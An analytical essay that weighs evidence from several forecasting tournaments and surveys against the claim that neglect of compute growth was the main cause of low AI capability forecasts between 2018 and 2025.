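# Evidence against compute neglect as the main cause of AI forecast misses

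## What the compute-neglect explanation claims and how to test it

Between about 2018 and 2025, many people wrote down forecasts of what artificial intelligence would be able to do and when, and many of those forecasts were too low or too late. For example, in August 2021 professional forecasters predicted the following June's scores on MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems used to score AI models) of high-school competition mathematics. The best models could solve about 5% of the problems at the time. By mid-2022 they solved about 50%, above the top of the forecasters' range. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts this in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*.

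One popular explanation for such misses is compute neglect. The amount of computation used to train the largest AI models has grown several-fold every year, mostly because developers have spent more money on it. On this explanation, forecasters failed to account for that growth and so expected slower progress than occurred. Few people doubt that this happened to some forecasters, but it is harder to tell whether it was the main cause of the misses. If it was, showing forecasters a chart of compute growth would have corrected most of their forecasts.

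### From dollars to effective compute

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, starts as a huge set of arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Aschenbrenner quotes estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. They put training compute at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

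An engineer would break that total into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and how long the chips work on that one model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses records of these, along with the utilisation rate, the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, and Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor over that period. By its median estimate, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that about a third came from longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. Epoch AI calculates that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could finish GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

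An economist would break the same total into spending and price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI assumed that that year's largest training run cost $61 million and that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range for GPT-4. The match is weak confirmation, because the $61 million began as a guess at GPT-4's cost. Some analysts add run length as a separate factor, because a firm that has already paid for its chips can put more FLOP into one model by training it for longer.

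Spending is the input that sets AI apart from the rest of computing. Aschenbrenner notes that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, gave perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a decade in its heyday. Training compute for frontier models has grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. He attributes the difference mainly to investment and partly to chips designed specially for AI.

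Models also improve without extra compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. In 2022, for example, DeepMind used its Chinchilla model to work out how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on, and Aschenbrenner estimates that this alone was worth at least a threefold increase in compute. The word "algorithmic" is a little narrow for what analysts include. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques.

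Effective compute combines all of this in one number. Write each quantity as a multiple of its value in some base year, and then:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × run length × algorithmic gain

The first three terms multiply to training compute. If in one year a developer doubles its spending, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and runs last 1.2 times as long, training compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third, effective compute rises by a factor of 3.6 × 3 = 10.8. The three components of the 3.6 are invented, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives yearly multiples of 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms from Epoch AI's data, with a product of 10.7 after rounding.

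Tom Davidson used a shorter form of the identity (software times FLOP per dollar times dollars) in his 2023 report on the speed of AI development for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He also pointed out that the factors' growth rates add, which makes the identity useful for forecasting. Compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, and software grows 3.0-fold, or 0.48. Effective compute therefore grows by a little over one order of magnitude a year, with slightly more than half of that coming from compute. The time until a capability arrives is the number of orders of magnitude it still needs divided by the number gained each year. A capability that needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, is eight years off at half an order of magnitude a year and about four years off at a full one.

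The identity has no term for data, which Davidson lists among his framework's limitations. It also assumes that a better method is worth the same factor at every scale, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to doubt this. Some methods help more in larger training runs, so part of what analysts record as algorithmic progress might not have appeared without the compute to exploit it. This makes the contributions of algorithms and compute harder to separate than the identity implies.

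### The case for compute neglect

Aschenbrenner has probably made the case to the widest audience. GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 had four years earlier, and he compares the improvement over those years to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He holds that models improve predictably with every order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and that the few people who anticipated GPT-4 had trusted the trend. He advises everyone else: "If you keep being surprised by AI capabilities, just start counting the OOMs."

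Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind now at Microsoft, goes further in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), arguing that everything else in AI follows from the growth in compute. He reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown a trillion-fold since 2010, from 10¹⁴ to over 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly sixfold a year. He says anyone who looks at the forces behind this growth will find the resulting capabilities "quite easy to predict". In his view, people go wrong because human intuition developed for walking and gathering, where twice the time brings twice the result. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post for general readers, extends the same idea beyond AI to the early spread of COVID-19 and forecasts of solar power. A quantity that doubles twice a year grows a million-fold in a decade, which few people grasp intuitively.

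So the argument has four steps. Compute drives capabilities; compute has grown along a steady exponential; people are bad at exponentials; therefore people who did not look at the compute trend guessed low. All of the premises have something going for them. The story of AI progress is "dominated by scale", as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), start from the observation that compute and the METR time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. (The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time.)

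Their model also offers the compute explanation something its popular advocates rarely claim, a way for compute to account for the algorithms as well. Let A be the level of algorithms and E the compute that developers spend on experiments. Whitfill and his co-authors assume

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β both positive,

where β captures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises and λ how much extra experiments help. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio holds steady only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. On this account, a forecaster who overlooked compute would have got algorithmic progress wrong too, and for the same reason. A lot hangs on the assumption that experiments, and not researchers, are the bottleneck. The three authors adopt it mainly because they find it plausible and it simplifies the mathematics,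 and they relax it in an appendix.

The popular versions of the explanation, from Aschenbrenner and Suleyman, don't credit AI progress to compute alone. Aschenbrenner says people have "dramatically underrated" algorithmic efficiency, which he estimates adds half an order of magnitude a year, the same as compute. Suleyman cites research in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. A forecaster who didn't count as they do could have misjudged either compute or algorithmic efficiency.

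### Three different mistakes

People who blame compute for a missed forecast may have any of three mistakes in mind.

A forecaster may have ignored compute altogether, for example by relying on last year's scores or a personal sense of how hard mathematics is, without asking how much bigger the next models will be. This is the only one of the three mistakes that should be called neglect.

Other forecasters knew the compute trend and expected it to slow. This was reasonable, because growth had slowed before. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* describes a slowdown once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP, and tentatively suggests that developers then had to wait for large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts another slowdown, because investors who face costs in the hundreds of billions of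 dollars and uncertain returns will scale up in steps, deploying products and checking the revenue before they commit more. If that forecast is wrong, Epoch AI will have misjudged investors rather than neglected compute.

Finally, a forecaster may have estimated compute about right but misjudged how much it would improve performance. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) argued that if scaling trends continued, increasing budgets and parameter counts would be "impractical" for achieving strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would likely need new algorithms. How wrong this was is debatable, since the models that later did well had better methods as well as more compute. Either way, a chart of compute growth would not have changed the forecast, because the paper had already taken scaling into account.

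Forecasters who put explicit numbers on compute, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did, help to tell these mistakes apart. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares figures from that forecasting contest, which closed in October 2022, with Epoch AI's. It finds that yearly spending growth accounted for the largest part of the difference in results, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. Underestimating spending growth supports a broad claim that compute caused the misses, but it is weak evidence of neglect because the forecaster had at least considered it.

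### Share of progress and share of error

Much of the evidence offered for compute neglect shows that compute grew enormously and capabilities grew with it. This does not settle where the forecasts went wrong, because forecasters may have already accounted for the growth in compute. Similarly, the sun causes most of the temperature difference between day and night, but it doesn't explain errors in weather forecasts, because forecasters already take it into account.

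Compute can cause most of the progress in AI without causing most of a forecast's error. Suppose that over some period training compute rises 1,000-fold and better methods add a factor of ten, so that effective compute rises 10,000-fold. Compute has supplied three of the four orders of magnitude, or 75% of the progress. Now suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, each predicted a rise of only 1,000-fold, which is too low by a factor of ten. Anna predicted compute correctly but expected no algorithmic progress, so none of her error came from compute. Ben predicted algorithmic progress correctly but expected compute to rise only 100-fold, so all of his error came from compute.

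In general, the share of the error that belongs to compute is

log(actual compute ÷ forecast compute) / log(actual effective compute ÷ forecast effective compute).

This expression does not include the share of progress that came from compute. An input can drive most of the progress and add nothing to the error if forecasters predicted its growth accurately. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a real case similar to Anna's, in which Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on compute trends, was close on spending but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

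### What should be true if neglect was the main cause

The explanation has consequences that anyone can check against the record.

1. Forecasts of compute should miss in the same direction as forecasts of capabilities. If the same people put compute about right, or too high, and still put benchmark scores too low, ignorance of compute cannot be the reason. One complication is that a person can give a sensible figure for compute when someone asks for it and then never use it when predicting a test score. The reasons that forecasters wrote down therefore matter alongside their numbers.

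2. People who tracked compute should have done well. Here the anecdotes point both ways. Ray Kurzweil, who reasoned from the falling price of computation, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional) would arrive in the late 2020s, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recalls. Cotra counted compute far more carefully twenty years later and arrived at a median of 2050. None of these dates has come due, and two bold early guesses would prove little even if they came true, since hardly anyone remembers the compute-watchers who guessed badly.

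3. Correcting the compute figure should remove most of the miss. Where a forecaster left behind an explicit model, anyone can put in the compute growth that really occurred, leave everything else alone and run it again, then do the same for algorithmic progress. The test could well favour the compute explanation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* concludes that the price of compute and the growth of spending could shift expected dates significantly. Because a date comes from dividing by a growth rate, the effects of separate corrections do not add up neatly, and it is worth trying each one alone before combining them.

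4. The spending should have been foreseeable before the results. A forecaster can only neglect a trend that was there to see. Davidson built the opposite order into part of his model, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains: at a moment he calls "wakeup", impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pour in more money, which pays for bigger training runs. If spending took off that way, nobody could have predicted it without first predicting the demonstrations, and a low forecast of spending is partly a result of the capability miss that it is meant to explain.

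## Forecasting tournaments that asked about both compute and capabilities

Testing whether compute forecasts missed in the same direction as capability forecasts requires people who forecast both at about the same time. Four forecasting exercises come close enough to be useful. Members of Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, answered questions on both from about the start of 2021. XPT's participants did the same in 2022. Two later surveys asked about benchmark scores alongside company revenue or data-centre capacity, which tend to move with training compute but are not the same thing.

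The two tournaments give conflicting evidence on whether compute neglect caused the misses. The Metaculus crowd overestimated compute and underestimated benchmark scores, while XPT's participants underestimated both.

### Compute too high, benchmarks too low

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus questions in 2019, and the tournament offered prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes the results. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Each had forecasts from roughly 25 to 100 people, and Prieto scored the combined forecast at the time the question closed.

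A combined forecast on Metaculus is a probability distribution, so Prieto looked at where in the distribution each outcome fell. If the crowd gives a 90% chance that the best score on a test will be below 80, and the score is exactly 80, the outcome is at the 90th percentile and progress was faster than the crowd expected. One such result means little, but over dozens of questions, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles if the crowd is unbiased and cluster near the top if it keeps underestimating progress. Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which lower is better, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text.

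He found no bias across the 69 questions as a whole. Using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a set of numbers with an expected distribution, he found no significant difference between the percentiles and an even spread. But the errors in the four categories of questions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both compute and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though less clearly so for economics.

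Prieto doubts that the compute questions had much to do with AI. If he is right, this result is weaker evidence against the compute explanation. Six of the ten questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. He notes that most of those machines run numerical simulations and that some of the top-ranked ones have no GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models. Two more questions asked how much graphics performance a dollar would buy from the best GPU. For January 2022 the crowd expected about 69 points per dollar and the actual figure was 23, the largest relative error on any compute question. Pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency miners had probably pushed up the price of graphics cards, so this error is weak evidence about whether forecasters understood AI training.

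The remaining two questions did concern training runs. In a Metaculus question opened in January 2021, forecasters estimated the size of the largest run by various dates in petaFLOPS-days. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For January 2022, the crowd's median was about 16,200 petaFLOPS-days and the outcome was 13,500. For February 2023, the median was 57,300 and the outcome was 31,700, or roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 2.7 × 10²⁴. Both outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, so the forecasts were respectable but a little high.

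The crowd also expected compute to grow very fast, so it did not overlook compute. When forecasting closed in April 2021, it predicted a training run about sixteen times as large as GPT-3's within two years. The largest known run turned out to be about nine times as large.

The overestimate depends on counting only public training runs. The later question came due in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had already trained the model, and if the question had counted it, the crowd's median would have been too low by a factor of 1.6 to 8, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its compute. But the benchmark questions also left out GPT-4. Among publicly known models, compute grew more slowly than the crowd expected and benchmark scores grew faster.

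The timing of the benchmark misses also fits poorly with the compute explanation. Training compute grows several-fold a year, so forecasters who ignore that growth should do much worse over two years than over four months. If the crowd were well calibrated, about a quarter of benchmark results would land above its 75th percentile. Seven of the 11 results due in June 2021 did, as did five of the 10 due in January 2022, but only three of the 11 due in February 2023. Forecasting had closed four to nine months before the first of these dates and nearly two years before the last, so results exceeded the 75th percentile most often when compute had the least time to grow.

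Several of the short-range surprises look like overconfidence. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the crowd gave a 50% chance that the record in June 2021 would be between 57.3 and 57.6. It reached 58.7. Gains of that size were not unusual for the benchmark, but as months passed without a new record, forecasters had concentrated their probability near the existing one.

These counts are small, and the questions changed a little over time. Five of the questions due in 2023 counted only models trained without extra data, which may have lowered the scores, although all three of that year's surprises came from those five. A more serious limitation is that 19 of the 32 resolved benchmark questions were about images, while the largest training runs of the period were for language models. Correctly predicting the size of the largest language models would not have helped much in forecasting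 object detection scores. The Metaculus results are therefore good evidence that this crowd knew compute was growing, but only moderate evidence about what went wrong with its benchmark forecasts.

### Both too low

The Forecasting Research Institute ran XPT from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier short-range questions, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another with written arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

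| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

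The superforecasters did badly. The experts did less badly than readers might expect from the institute's summary that both groups underestimated progress, since they gave one of the outcomes a 43.5% chance, which is hardly a miss. The four outcomes also overlap because the same few families of language models improved on all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

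The compute explanation gets its best support from XPT participants' forecasts of the cost of the compute in the largest AI experiment. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* treats $10 million to $70 million as the 90% range around it. Epoch AI estimated that someone had already spent about $60 million by 2023, so spending passed the median more than a year early. The experts' median for 2024, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, was also about $60 million, which put them roughly a year behind. A later Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, resolved at $178 million for the first year it listed. That is about five times the superforecasters' figure, though the two may not cover the same year.

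The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow about 9% a year, when training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. The tournament's discussions did not improve the forecasts for 2030 spending. The experts started far above the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts substantially after hearing the arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly.

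The superforecasters also underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. The organisers asked for the lowest price of a unit of computing speed on a widely used processor, and the superforecasters' answers imply that a dollar would buy less than a fifth as many FLOP in 2024 as Ajeya Cotra had projected for 2025. Most of this gap comes from the question's wording, because participants were forecasting the retail price at launch, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. The forecast was still too low after allowing for that difference. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of what a dollar bought was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that some participants had used price data so old that they predicted future chips would cost more than existing ones.

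Participants also forecast algorithmic progress, measured by how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on the ImageNet benchmark. The superforecasters' medians imply that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate from past data was a halving every nine months, or 2.5 times a year. The forecast period has not ended, and progress on one image task may not match progress in general. But if the historical rate is a fair guide, these forecasters underestimated spending and progress in both chips and algorithms. Compute neglect explains the errors on spending and chips, but not the one on algorithms.

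### Benchmarks roughly right, revenue far off

Participants in the 2025 survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments to the public, did much better. The 421 respondents forecast the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior and mostly convinced that AI would progress quickly. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

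| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

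The second score listed for SWE-bench Verified and for FrontierMath is from o3, an OpenAI model announced around the time of the survey. The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, and it was far off only on Cybench.

The same people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had reasoned that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

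So a group can badly underestimate the money in AI and still forecast benchmarks well. This is only mild evidence against the compute explanation, because the survey had no question on training compute, and much of a year's revenue arrives too late to pay for the models that set that year's records. Companies train those models with money from investors and earlier customers. A forecaster could therefore be right about compute in 2025 and wrong about revenue, and the survey results can't distinguish that person from one who never considered compute.

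Results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were closer to the older pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. In the November–December 2025 wave, members forecast the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one quarter's problems, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

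GPT-5.2 solved five of that quarter's 15 hard problems, while the four best models before it had solved one each. With so few problems, a couple of lucky solutions can double a score, but even with bad luck GPT-5.2 would probably have beaten 14%, or about two problems.

The panel's infrastructure question was about electrical capacity, not spending. The median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres, those of 100 megawatts or more, to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That forecast implies growth of about 17% a year and is within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The superforecasters expected 86. The question's earliest target date is the end of 2026, so it has not resolved. Even when it does, we won't learn much about training from it, because data centres of that size also run search engines, video services and other services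 that large companies host. So far, LEAP adds another benchmark forecast that was too low, but no resolved compute forecast to compare it with.

### Forecasters against a trend line

Compute neglect implies that forecasters lacked a particular piece of information. One way to test this is to see how accurately someone could have forecast without that information.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT's participants with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend in the quantity being forecast. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

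The institute reasonably cautions against reading too much into the comparison, which covers all 38 resolved questions, because many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule is hard to beat on such questions. For MATH, however, assuming no change would have produced a very poor forecast.

Evidence from AI questions alone is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI read the explanations from a few dozen AI Digest respondents, and the Cybench miss seemed to come partly from people who went by how hard the test felt instead of extrapolating existing benchmark trends. Some of the Metaculus crowd's worst short-range misses were similar. On PASCAL-Context, a test in which models label the regions of an image, the record that beat the forecast was unremarkable given several years of earlier progress, but forecasters had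 drifted towards predicting no change.

Ignorance of compute need not, on its own, produce a low forecast. Someone who knew nothing about compute could have extended the trend in past scores and done about as well as the tournament's participants, or better. Defenders of the compute explanation can reply that scores rise steadily because compute does, so this person would be relying on compute growth without knowing it. That is probably right, and extending the trend could become less reliable if compute growth slows.

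Trend lines need past data, which a new benchmark such as LiveCodeBench Pro barely has. They also miss changes of pace. The AI Digest respondents, for example, extended two- to threefold revenue growth into a year when revenue grew nearly fivefold.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Metaculus and XPT arises because their compute questions covered different things. Most of the Metaculus questions were about supercomputers and graphics cards, while XPT's were about the price of chips and the cost of the largest experiment. Two people who agreed on how many FLOP the next model would take could still give very different costs, depending on whether they counted the retail price of the chips, a large company's discounted price or the rent for a few months.

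The Metaculus questions on training runs also resolved earlier, before GPT-4 was public, while XPT's question on cost resolved afterward. Spending looks much flatter when measured at the earlier date. XPT's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had to predict what companies would spend in a market that did not yet exist.

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months, but later work with more data put the doubling time nearer six months. A Metaculus forecaster who extrapolated from the 2018 figure in 2021 would have forecast too much compute. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that many XPT participants instead estimated the cost of current runs and applied a modest multiplier, which mostly ignores the exponential trend. Compute neglect is therefore a fair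 description of some XPT forecasters but a poor one of the Metaculus crowd.

Forecast accuracy may depend as much on who took part as on how they reasoned. Metaculus draws people who follow AI closely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the 2021 contest on the MATH benchmark, the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform fell furthest short. The AI Digest respondents had chosen to take a survey about fast AI progress. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, some of whom may never have seen LiveCodeBench Pro before answering a question about it.

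### How to read a joint miss

Errors in opposite directions are more informative than errors in the same direction. When a group underestimates both compute and capabilities, as XPT's did, there are at least three possible causes. Low compute forecasts may have caused the low capability forecasts, which is the compute explanation. The forecasters may have been cautious or poorly informed about AI in general, and this may have led to both errors. Or they may have underestimated capabilities first, then reasoned that nobody would pay for enormous training runs of systems that did so little.

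In XPT, experts gave a higher figure than superforecasters for the largest training run, $60 million against $35 million, and on average gave the AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability. This fits the compute explanation, but it is also what we would expect if experts simply knew more about AI. The comparison is weaker still because the two expert figures come from different groups. Too few AI specialists answered the compute questions for the organisers to analyse them separately, so the $60 million comes from experts of every kind, including those on nuclear weapons and climate, whereas the probabilities in the table come from AI specialists.

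General caution about technology does not fit XPT's record either, because its participants were too optimistic about climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A group that could not grasp exponential growth of any kind should have been too pessimistic about these technologies as well, so whatever held down its AI forecasts was more specific.

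If the superforecasters' errors on money and chips together led them to underestimate compute thirtyfold, about what a fivefold error on each would give, they were off by one and a half orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by a little over one order of magnitude a year, so the correction would bring their dates forward by less than a year and a half. People who gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold by July 2025 would probably still have found it unlikely with that much more time. This rough calculation assumes that they had a view of how compute turns into mathematical ability, which most of them may not have had.

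A better test would compare individual forecasters. If compute neglect contributed to the misses, the people who came closest on the cost of the largest training run should also have come closest on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad. None of the write-ups of these four exercises makes that comparison. Prieto analysed only the combined Metaculus forecast, which cannot show differences between individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute did test whether individual accuracy was linked to beliefs about existential risk, and found correlations close to zero.

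XPT's data would allow a weak first test of whether forecasters who were more accurate on compute were also more accurate on AI capabilities. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each compute question, and with 32 people a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be distinguishable from chance. A positive result also wouldn't rule out a common cause, since people who follow AI closely will tend to do better on both kinds of question. Any analysis would at least have to test whether accuracy on compute is a better predictor of accuracy on AI benchmarks than accuracy on other topics, such as hydrogen prices.

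To separate the explanations properly, the organisers of a future tournament could show a random half of the participants a chart of training compute and spending before they forecast benchmark scores, and show the other half an irrelevant chart. A large gap between the two groups' forecasts would be direct evidence that forecasters didn't know the compute trend and would have used it. XPT's written discussions are the closest to such a test so far, and they moved the better-informed group's forecasts of 2030 spending in the wrong direction.

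## The reasons forecasters gave

A low forecast of a test score may come from someone who never thought about training compute, or from someone who studied it and expected it to stop growing. A written explanation sometimes shows which, but the number alone doesn't. XPT's teams summarised their arguments on each question, a few dozen AI Digest respondents commented on their forecasts, and LEAP's panelists explain theirs in every survey.

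The forecasters' explanations show little sign that they simply ignored compute. Many forecasters knew that compute had been growing and expected the growth to fade. Others made mistakes that had little to do with compute, such as starting from an out-of-date figure.

### Teams that expected spending to level off

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the summaries of eight teams on the cost of the largest AI experiment.

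Many of the low forecasts came from applying a modest multiplier to current costs. One team wrote that its members disagreed mainly over this approach, and its median fell among the forecasts that used it. Members with high estimates followed Cotra, who expected spending to climb quickly until it hit limits such as company budgets. The whole team therefore had access to the case for fast growth, and at least half its members still forecast lower spending.

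Forecasters had reasons for treating current training costs as a guide to future ones. One team thought costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for years, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model from 2022, had cost about the same. Another team checked the trend that OpenAI published in 2018. If the trend had held, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The team added that, on this trend, the cost would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of the biggest companies.

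That check was sensible, but OpenAI's trend was too steep, so the team concluded that costs had flattened when they were only growing more slowly than OpenAI had said. This error counts in favor of the compute explanation, since it made the forecast of spending too low. But it is hard to call it neglect, because the team was misled partly by the best-known chart of compute growth at the time.

Several teams also expected developers to run short of text. DeepMind's Chinchilla result implied that models should train on much more text for their size. One team reasoned that there would not be enough for models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and predicted that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But the same result also made training more efficient, so developers could build the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. These teams mostly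 made the mistake of expecting developers to save the money. One of them thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would make spending level off or even fall after 2030.

The teams that worried about a shortage of text also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, the possibility that researchers had been spending to show off, and a general view that no experiment should run for more than a few months. At least four of the eight teams discussed OpenAI's trend, Cotra's projections or the shortage of text, so teams commonly considered compute growth and discounted it.

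The teams treated algorithmic progress in much the same way. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. One team extrapolated this rate. Four more years would multiply the gain by 44^(4/7), or about 8.7, for a total of about 382 by 2024, and ten more years would bring it to almost 9,800. Members of another team objected that rates this high rarely last. A third team noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's leaderboard for this measure. Forecasts at or below the median generally assumed that progress would slow.

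One team suggested that researchers would stop making models bigger when it forecast spending, but when it forecast efficiency, it suggested that progress might stall because researchers were so focused on extremely large models. Either argument could be right, but they can hardly both be. Different members may have contributed them, so the conflict doesn't prove muddled thinking, but we would expect it if people found reasons to lower each forecast in turn.

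### Hard tests and cautious companies

In the AI Digest survey, the largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI found that, besides those who thought the tasks were too hard, many respondents expected companies to hold back good results. They thought a high score would invite scrutiny by suggesting that a model could help with cyberattacks. Someone who reasoned this way could have been right about what models could do and still have forecast the published score too low.

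Respondents made a similar argument about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. But a company that wanted to hide risks would also have hidden those from cyberattacks and autonomous models, where respondents correctly expected higher ratings. Epoch AI thinks the main mistake was about biology. Many respondents argued that models would not devise truly novel threats, but a model could also reach the high rating by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of threat. Respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

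The revenue miss was different because many respondents did extrapolate, but growth then sped up. Misreading the question probably wasn't the main problem. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, as the question asked, two clearly meant full-year revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell.

Epoch AI does not list training compute among the reasons for any of these misses. A general lack of faith in AI does not explain them either, since respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse.

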